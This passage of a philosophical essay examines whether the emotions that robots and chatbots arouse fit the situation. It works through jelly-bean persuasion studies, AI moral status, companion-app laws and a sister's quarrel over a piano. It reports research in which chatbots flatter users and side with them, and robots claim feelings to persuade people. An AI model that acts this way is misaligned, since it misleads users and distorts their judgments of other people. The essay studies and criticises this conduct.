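Robots can make similar appeals. In *It Would Make Me Happy if You Used My Guess*, Saunderson and Nejat (2019) had two small robots use ten strategies between them to try to influence 200 people's estimates of how many jelly beans were in a jar. According to U of T Engineering News, Saunderson expected the logical strategy to work best. In that strategy, the robot said that its computer vision system could detect a certain number of beans. The emotional strategy, in which the robot said that it would be happy if the person used its guess, did slightly better. In a follow-up, *Investigating Strategies for Robot Persuasion in Social Human–Robot Interaction*, Saunderson and Nejat (2022) found that the emotional strategy influenced people significantly more than either the logical strategy or a neutral robot.

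The wish to please a robot fits only if the robot can be pleased. Even then, it is irrelevant to estimating how many beans are in a jar, because nobody's happiness affects the number of beans. People shouldn't change their estimate to please a child either, unless they care more about the child than about the answer.

In another experiment, a cleaning robot asked people to move because it was just a poor cleaner with a job to do. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) discusses this case alongside the jelly beans. Sympathy would be relevant here, since moving would help the robot, but it fits only if the robot minds waiting. Babel and colleagues count a machine's claim to have feelings as the most serious of their four levels of deception because, they say, present machines can't have them. They also say they are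 agnostic about whether AI could be sentient, which is in tension with that reasoning. A designer does wrong by programming a robot to say it would be happy if she has no reason to think this true, even if she can't be sure it is false.

### Guilt when nobody knows

Some philosophers think AI systems with moral status could arrive soon, while others think none ever will. Suppose Theo has read about this and thinks there is a 5% chance that Juno has interests. One night he is drunk and types something vicious.

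Whether Theo's guilt fits depends on whether Juno has interests, regardless of what he believes. His uncertainty affects whether his evidence warrants the guilt. Scaling the guilt down to 5% of what he would feel about insulting a friend wouldn't make it fit. As with Jones's anger at his landlord, the scaled-down guilt would be too weak if Juno has interests and misplaced if Juno has none.

Caution suits uncertainty about whether anyone is there better than guilt over an injury does. Theo can decide not to type such things to Juno again because somebody might be there, much as he would slow down outside a school in the holidays in case a child was nearby. He might also feel some guilt about having taken the risk, but that guilt would be about his own carelessness, not an injury to Juno.

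Even if Theo knew that Juno had interests, he would also have to know which ones. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine a sentient AI that has the abilities and interests of a mouse but seems human to its users. Concern for it would be the right kind of emotion, but concern as strong as we feel for a person would be excessive. They also note that an AI system might be able to copy itself, merge with its copies or restore itself from a backup, so what we call its death could matter to it more or less than ours does to us, or in some quite different way.

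Asking Juno doesn't help much. Its replies sound human because the model learned from human writing, so a claim to be lonely is weak evidence of loneliness. A claim to be content could be just as misleading, as in another of Schwitzgebel and Sebo's cases, where a company builds sentient assistants that want rest but designs them to express satisfaction at the prospect of working 168 hours a week.

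### Designing for the right feelings

Schwitzgebel and Sebo propose an Emotional Alignment Design Policy, under which designers should build AI systems so that users' emotional reactions appropriately reflect the systems' capacities and moral status. The policy applies the idea of fit to a whole product, not just a single appeal. A design can go wrong by making people feel too much, as when a parent wants to buy luxury features for a chatbot with money her children need for emergency dental care. It can make them feel too little, as it would if an AI with all the interests of an adult human were shut in a plain box and could plead for its life only by warning that deleting the program would cancel its tasks. It can also arouse the wrong kind of feeling, as it would if a system screamed when it was happy.

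People can't match their feelings to a moral status they don't know. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that the policy assumes we can assess a system's moral standing with reasonable confidence. Schwitzgebel and Sebo anticipate this objection and suggest that chatbots could explain the uncertainty when users ask. They also suggest that systems more likely to matter could have more features like faces and voices. But they say the aim is to make users appropriately uncertain, not confident that the system matters a middling amount. Adding such features may conflict with that aim, because a slightly expressive face seems more likely to make Theo care slightly about Juno than to make him unsure whether to care at all. Telling him that nobody knows whether Juno matters, and why, looks more promising.

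Schwitzgebel has also proposed avoiding the problem by building only systems that clearly lack moral standing or clearly have it. According to the same survey, a clean gap between the two kinds of system is unlikely.

Others deny that moral status depends on what is inside a system. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) draws on the philosophers David Gunkel, who argues for a relational approach, and Mark Coeckelbergh, who thinks moral status grows through social practices. On such a view, Theo's two years of treating Juno as a friend might help make his guilt fit. The paper cites an experiment by Ladak and colleagues with 1,163 participants, in which people were more willing to give an AI moral consideration if it had a body, behaved helpfully, made its own decisions or expressed emotions.

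The relational view is right that loyalty depends on a shared history, but it has an awkward consequence for manipulation. A company can add every feature on that list. If users' responses then created moral status, the company could make their guilt fit simply by arousing it often enough, whereas Gordon had to actually bring his neighbor soup. Defenders could reply that only some social practices count, but they would need to explain why a practice that a company designed to sell subscriptions doesn't.

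An unfitting feeling can sometimes do a lot of good. Babel and colleagues suggest that it might be permissible, with strict safeguards, for a machine to tell a suicidal person that it will miss them if they die. Schwitzgebel and Sebo discuss designs that aim at less harmful feelings instead of accurate ones. They admit that these designs arguably involve deception, and leave open whether they are justified. Most of us would forgive the lie if it kept someone alive until a human arrived, but the person's sense of being missed would still be unfitting.

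### What the law requires

Schwitzgebel and Sebo compare emotionally misleading AI to cigars and beer, which free societies let adults enjoy at their own risk. They suggest governments might allow companies to sell such AI to adults with a clear label, but not to children.

New York and California require something close to labelling. Since November 2025, New York has required companion apps to tell users that they aren't communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during it. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a notice wherever a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, and regular reminders for users the company knows are children. Both laws also require companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires similar disclosure, and Article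 5 bans certain manipulative techniques. Babel and colleagues think that systems claiming emotions of their own may already be illegal under these rules.

Disclosure would do little for Theo, who has never thought Juno was human. The people who politely excused themselves to Jessie knew they were talking to an AI. As Schwitzgebel and Sebo observe, if a system has an expressive face and a label saying it isn't sentient, someone might believe the label and still have the wrong feeling toward the system. A reminder could still help a user who has begun to forget they are talking to an AI, particularly a child.

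China has regulated humanlike AI services since July 2026. The draft rules that its regulators published in December 2025 required companion services to stop promptly when a user asked to leave, and barred them from obstructing the exit. An inspector could check this by saying goodbye to an app a few hundred times, as De Freitas and colleagues did, without having to decide whether anything in the app is lonely.

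## Can an AI system know whether the emotion it arouses fits the user's situation?

Theo felt guilty about Juno itself, but people also ask chatbots about other people in their lives. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked an AI for relationship advice.

Suppose Bea tells a chatbot that her sister Tess has sold their late mother's piano. "She knew what it meant to me and she didn't even ask," she writes, and asks whether to tell Tess that she isn't coming to her wedding. If the chatbot calls the sale a betrayal, Bea will probably get angrier. Whether that appeal is legitimate depends on whether anger at Tess fits the situation, and the chatbot has heard only Bea's side.

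In fact, Tess emailed Bea twice to say that the storage company was about to scrap the piano, then sold it the day before the deadline. Bea had stopped opening Tess's emails after an earlier argument, so she believes it when she tells the chatbot that nobody asked her.

### What the system would have to find out

The table lists what the system needs in order to judge whether its reply would arouse a fitting anger.

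| What it needs to know | What it has | Where it might get more |
|---|---|---|
| What Tess did, and why | Bea's account | Bea, if it asks her |
| What Bea cares about | The piano mattered to her | Earlier conversations, if the app stores them |
| What evidence Bea has | What she says she saw and heard | Asking her how she knows |
| How angry she already is | Her wording, and perhaps her voice | Asking her |
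| How the reply will affect her | Patterns in other people's writing | Her next message |

An AI system often knows too little about a user's situation to tell whether an emotion fits it. Anthropic's guidance for its chatbot Claude acknowledges that Claude typically can't verify what users say about themselves. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that an assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation".

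Bea's message shows some of what she cares about, but she wrote it while angry. If de Sousa is right that emotions control what stands out to us, people writing in anger will mention the concerns that feed it and leave out the others. Bea may also care a great deal about not losing her only sister, and nothing she typed would show it.

The system is in a better position to judge Bea's evidence. She saw that the piano was gone, but she inferred that Tess hadn't tried to ask her. A careful reader can notice this difference without knowing anything about the family, and can ask how Bea found out about the sale.

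To estimate how angry Bea is, the system has to read emotion from text. She might be typing in capitals because she is furious, or she might always type that way. Some systems could also hear her voice or see her face, but these are uncertain signs too. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act says that the expression of emotion varies considerably across cultures and situations, and even within one person. Even a perfect reading of Bea's anger would not show how angry she should be.

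### Tests that come with the whole story

*Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that some models did as well as people on a test of emotion understanding, though apparently by different means. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) gave models multiple-choice questions about emotional dilemmas, such as how to reply to a late-night text from a friend who has just been through a breakup, and all of them scored below 65%. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and found that those good at recognising emotions often failed to stay coherently empathetic in conversation.

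All these models have since had successors, which may do better. But even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could judge Bea's case. A multiple-choice question with a correct answer has to contain enough information to settle that answer, and Bea's message doesn't. The questions also mostly concern what people feel and how to respond to them, not whether the feeling fits. (On that question, the two models that Chen and Eger tested matched the verdicts of their human panel only weakly.)

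### Siding with whoever is typing

Having only one side of a story would do less harm if chatbots responded cautiously. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

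The readers saw only the same self-serving account that the models read, and they still concluded that the writer had behaved badly. So missing facts can't explain why the models so often disagreed with the readers.

Readers had judged every writer in this set to be in the wrong, so the models could err only in the writer's favor. But the models also tended to side with users on other prompts. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, they endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 48% more often than people did. On statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a supervisor's signature onto a document, 47% of the replies that took a clear position endorsed the act.

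Cheng and colleagues call this *social sycophancy*, meaning excessive affirmation of the user's actions, views and self-image. It can reduce a fitting emotion as well as arouse an unfitting one. In one of their examples, a user admits they may have done something wrong, and the AI replies that they did what was right for them. If Bea had started to feel guilty about the unopened emails, a reply like that could make her stop feeling guilty.

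They then tested how such replies affect people by asking 800 Americans to recall a real conflict from their lives and discuss it over eight turns with one of two versions of a model. One version endorsed what the person had done and the other disapproved of it. People whose model endorsed them ended up about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they were in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or try to put things right.

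Another 1,605 people imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma taken from the forum, and each read one reply. How right they felt differed by 1.5 to 2 points depending on the reply. Cheng and colleagues also found that 75% of participants who read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault in their messages to the other person in the conflict, compared with 50% of those who read an endorsing one.

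The endorsing replies could influence people without attacking anybody, because they were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. Simon influenced Helen in much the same way, by talking about one thing every evening until she stopped thinking about the rest.

These results have limits. Participants rated how right they felt, not how angry they were, though the two are probably connected, since anger presents its object as a wrong. All participants were in the United States and took part in English. The comparison also left out neutral replies because people tended to take them as agreement, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from endorsement making people surer of themselves and how much from disapproval making them less sure.

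In the live chats, the researchers decided beforehand which side each model would take, so its verdict didn't depend on what had happened. Nobody knew who had been at fault. Cheng and colleagues treat a weaker wish to apologise as a harm, which it is if the person was in the wrong, as in the forum dilemmas. But some of the 800 people had probably been wronged, and the disapproving model may have made them feel sorry for something that wasn't their fault.

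### Deciding what is relevant

Even if the system somehow knew everything about the quarrel, it would still have to work out which facts bear on whether Bea should be angry. The storage company's deadline is clearly relevant, unlike the make of the piano. It is harder to say whether it matters that Tess paid for their mother's funeral, or that Bea hadn't played for 15 years.

Noggle says that the lack of a procedure for deciding what is relevant has long troubled AI researchers. He is referring to the frame problem. In its original form, the problem was how a machine that reasons from explicit rules could tell, without checking every fact, which ones an action leaves unchanged. A robot that moves a piano needs to update the piano's location, but it shouldn't have to reconsider the colour of the ceiling. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor, whom Noggle cites, broadened this into the question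 of how any mind picks out what is relevant.

Noggle was writing in 1996, and today's language models learn from human writing instead of working through explicit rules. They can often pick out the important facts in a story, which people also do without a procedure. So his point doesn't show that a system can't judge relevance, but it does mean we can't check its judgment against a correct method. We can only test it on many cases and see whether the results are sensible. OpenAI's rules for grey areas similarly list considerations "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule".

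Bea's case is also difficult because her message leaves out the most relevant fact. To consider that fact, a system would need to have learned what people usually omit from stories like hers. Training on many family quarrels might teach a model this quite well, but its training also rewarded it for agreeing, which may interfere.

### Standards for a system that may have no beliefs

On Noggle's persuader-relative standard, a chatbot manipulates Bea if it tries to arouse an anger that it thinks she shouldn't feel. It is unclear whether a chatbot thinks such things. Asking it doesn't settle this, since its answer comes from the same model that wrote the reply. Some systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and one could search that reasoning for signs that the system had judged Bea to be wrong and then flattered her. Anthropic says it wants Claude's visible reasoning to reflect what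 drives its behaviour. If it succeeded, Noggle's standard would be easier to apply to Claude than to Judith or Iago.

We can also look at how developers trained the system. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes examining incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people in some way if doing so increases its reward during training. To find this out, we need to know how the developers assigned rewards, but not what the system believes. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the endorsing replies as better and said they were more likely to come back for advice. A chatbot trained partly on ratings like these has an incentive to agree with Bea.

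Under a target-relative standard, it would matter only whether Bea thinks her anger fits. A chatbot can easily find this out, and a flattering one would nearly always meet the standard. Participants often described the models that agreed with them as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

The objective standard is whether Tess really wronged Bea. A system can't apply it while Bea is typing, but its developers can apply it beforehand to invented quarrels whose facts they have set. They can also write the same quarrel twice, once in Bea's voice and once in Tess's. If the system tells each sister that she has every right to be furious with the other, its replies depend on who is asking. Both versions must contain the same facts, because if Bea leaves out the emails and Tess mentions them, it may be reasonable to sympathise with both.

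This experiment also tests for carelessness like Priya's, and we can run it without deciding whether the system has beliefs.

### What the rules say

Anthropic published a new version of its guidance for Claude, which it calls a constitution, in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). It allows Claude to influence people by appealing to their emotions "in ways that are accurate and relevant". This is close to the fit test with a relevance condition added. It has no separate requirement that the emotion be proportionate, but if emotions represent how bad things are, an excessive emotion is already inaccurate.

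The constitution also warns that Claude may be manipulating someone if it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing them, or if it expects them to be upset on finding out. This test would catch Jack, who could hardly tell Jill why he had brought up the layoffs. It might also catch a chatbot that sides with everybody, since Bea would probably be upset to learn that Tess got the same sympathy for the opposite story.

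Elsewhere, the document defines manipulation as influence through illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency. This definition has the same weakness as other accounts based on bypassing reason. A reply that calls Tess's behaviour a betrayal doesn't bypass Bea's reasoning, because she will reason about it at length. The requirement of accuracy and relevance better explains what is wrong with the reply.

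OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes a rule against sycophancy that applies most directly to Bea. The Decoder quotes an earlier statement of the aim, that models should act like "a firm sounding board" and not hand out praise. In its 2026 article, OpenAI explains that objectivity is a default that users can override only by saying so. If Bea told the model to take her side, she would know why it was agreeing with her.

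Both companies are describing their aims. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of the gap between such documents and what models do, gives the example of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, whose flattery went against OpenAI's published rules.

The EU's ban on manipulative AI is binding, but it covers much less. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them into a decision that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A technique can be prohibited because of its effect, even if its objective wasn't to distort people's behaviour. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as long as it is open and gives people accurate, relevant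 information. One reply that encourages Bea's anger would almost certainly be legal, even if she misses the wedding because of it.

The Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the Commission, this covers inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices, but not from what people write. The ban would therefore allow an employer's chatbot to estimate an employee's anger from her messages, but not from her voice.

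### Four ways to answer Bea

The system could first ask a question, such as what Tess said when Bea asked her about the piano. Bea would have to reply that she hasn't asked. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and choose the best reply for all of them. Suppose 1,000 people send a message like Bea's, and 300 of them have left out something that would make their anger unfitting. A reply that encourages anger straight away misleads those 300. If the system first asks a question that leads 200 of them to mention what they left out, it can encourage anger in the other 800, of whom only 100, or 12.5%, will be wrong to feel it. These numbers are invented, but one extra message could greatly reduce the number of people misled.

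Questions can also steer people. "Has she always treated you like this?" would bring out more reasons for anger, and Iago used leading questions to make Othello jealous. Asking may also waste time when someone is in danger.

The reply could instead make its sympathy conditional on Bea's account. "If Tess knew what the piano meant to you and sold it without trying to reach you, you have good reason to be angry" is true whatever Tess did. The system can judge this without knowing the facts, just as we judged how much anger would fit if Colin had cancelled to go to a party. But Bea may hear only the second half. Cheng and colleagues found that people often interpret neutral replies as implicit agreement, so a bare "if" probably isn't enough. A better reply would also raise what could change the answer, for example by asking, "Is there any chance she tried to tell you and the message didn't get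 through?"

Using gentler language is less promising. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like made no significant difference to how right people thought they were. A calm reply telling Bea she did nothing wrong may mislead her as much as an indignant one.

Trying to make Bea herself less angry is riskier. If Tess had emptied their father's bank account, a reply that soothed Bea would do to her what the charming letting agent did to Jones, and a chatbot that soothed everybody would do it to many people. Aiming for moderate anger because the facts are uncertain isn't safe either, for the same reason that scaling down Jones's anger at his landlord wasn't. But the system can avoid making Bea angrier until it knows more, without trying to talk her out of the anger she already has.

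The fourth option is to name other emotions that fit. Whether anger at Tess fits depends on what she did and why, but sadness fits either way, because the piano was their mother's, Bea loved it, and it is gone. The system can therefore acknowledge Bea's sadness with some confidence while it finds out what Tess did and why.

Anthropic's constitution includes a similar case, in which someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done anything differently. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done. It can say that hindsight makes things clearer than they were at the time, and that the grief reflects how much the person cared. This response is kind and leaves room for any guilt that fits. But the constitution also counts selective emphasis as a possible form of deception, and naming other emotions can be selective in this way. If the system kept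 returning to Bea's sadness to avoid discussing whether Tess had behaved badly, it would be crowding out an emotion that might fit, as Simon did.

### A friend who has heard one side

Bea might have rung her friend Carys instead. Carys wouldn't have known about the emails either, and she might well have said that Tess had always been selfish. Most advice about quarrels comes from people who have heard one side, and we don't usually call them manipulative for it.

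The Reddit study may also make human advisers look more candid than they usually are, because the forum's readers were strangers who had nothing to lose by telling a writer that he had behaved badly. Carys will see Bea at work on Monday and might prefer to keep the peace. Researchers would have to compare chatbots with friends to find out which are more sycophantic.

Still, Carys has some advantages over a chatbot. She may have met Tess, and may know that Bea tends to leave things out when she is upset. She can also find out how her advice turned out and change her mind. If she gets it wrong, she misleads one person, whereas a chatbot with the same habit misleads everyone who writes to it with a similar story.

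Bea can also allow for Carys's loyalty, as jurors do for a defence lawyer's. This is harder with a chatbot that seems to have no side. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed person more, but the label made no significant difference to how much the reply influenced them. Endorsement had a stronger effect on those who thought their adviser was objective. A chatbot that has heard only one side should therefore say so, even though a friend rarely needs to.

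Either of them could suggest that Bea find out why Tess sold the piano before she decides about the wedding. Carys could also ring Tess and ask.
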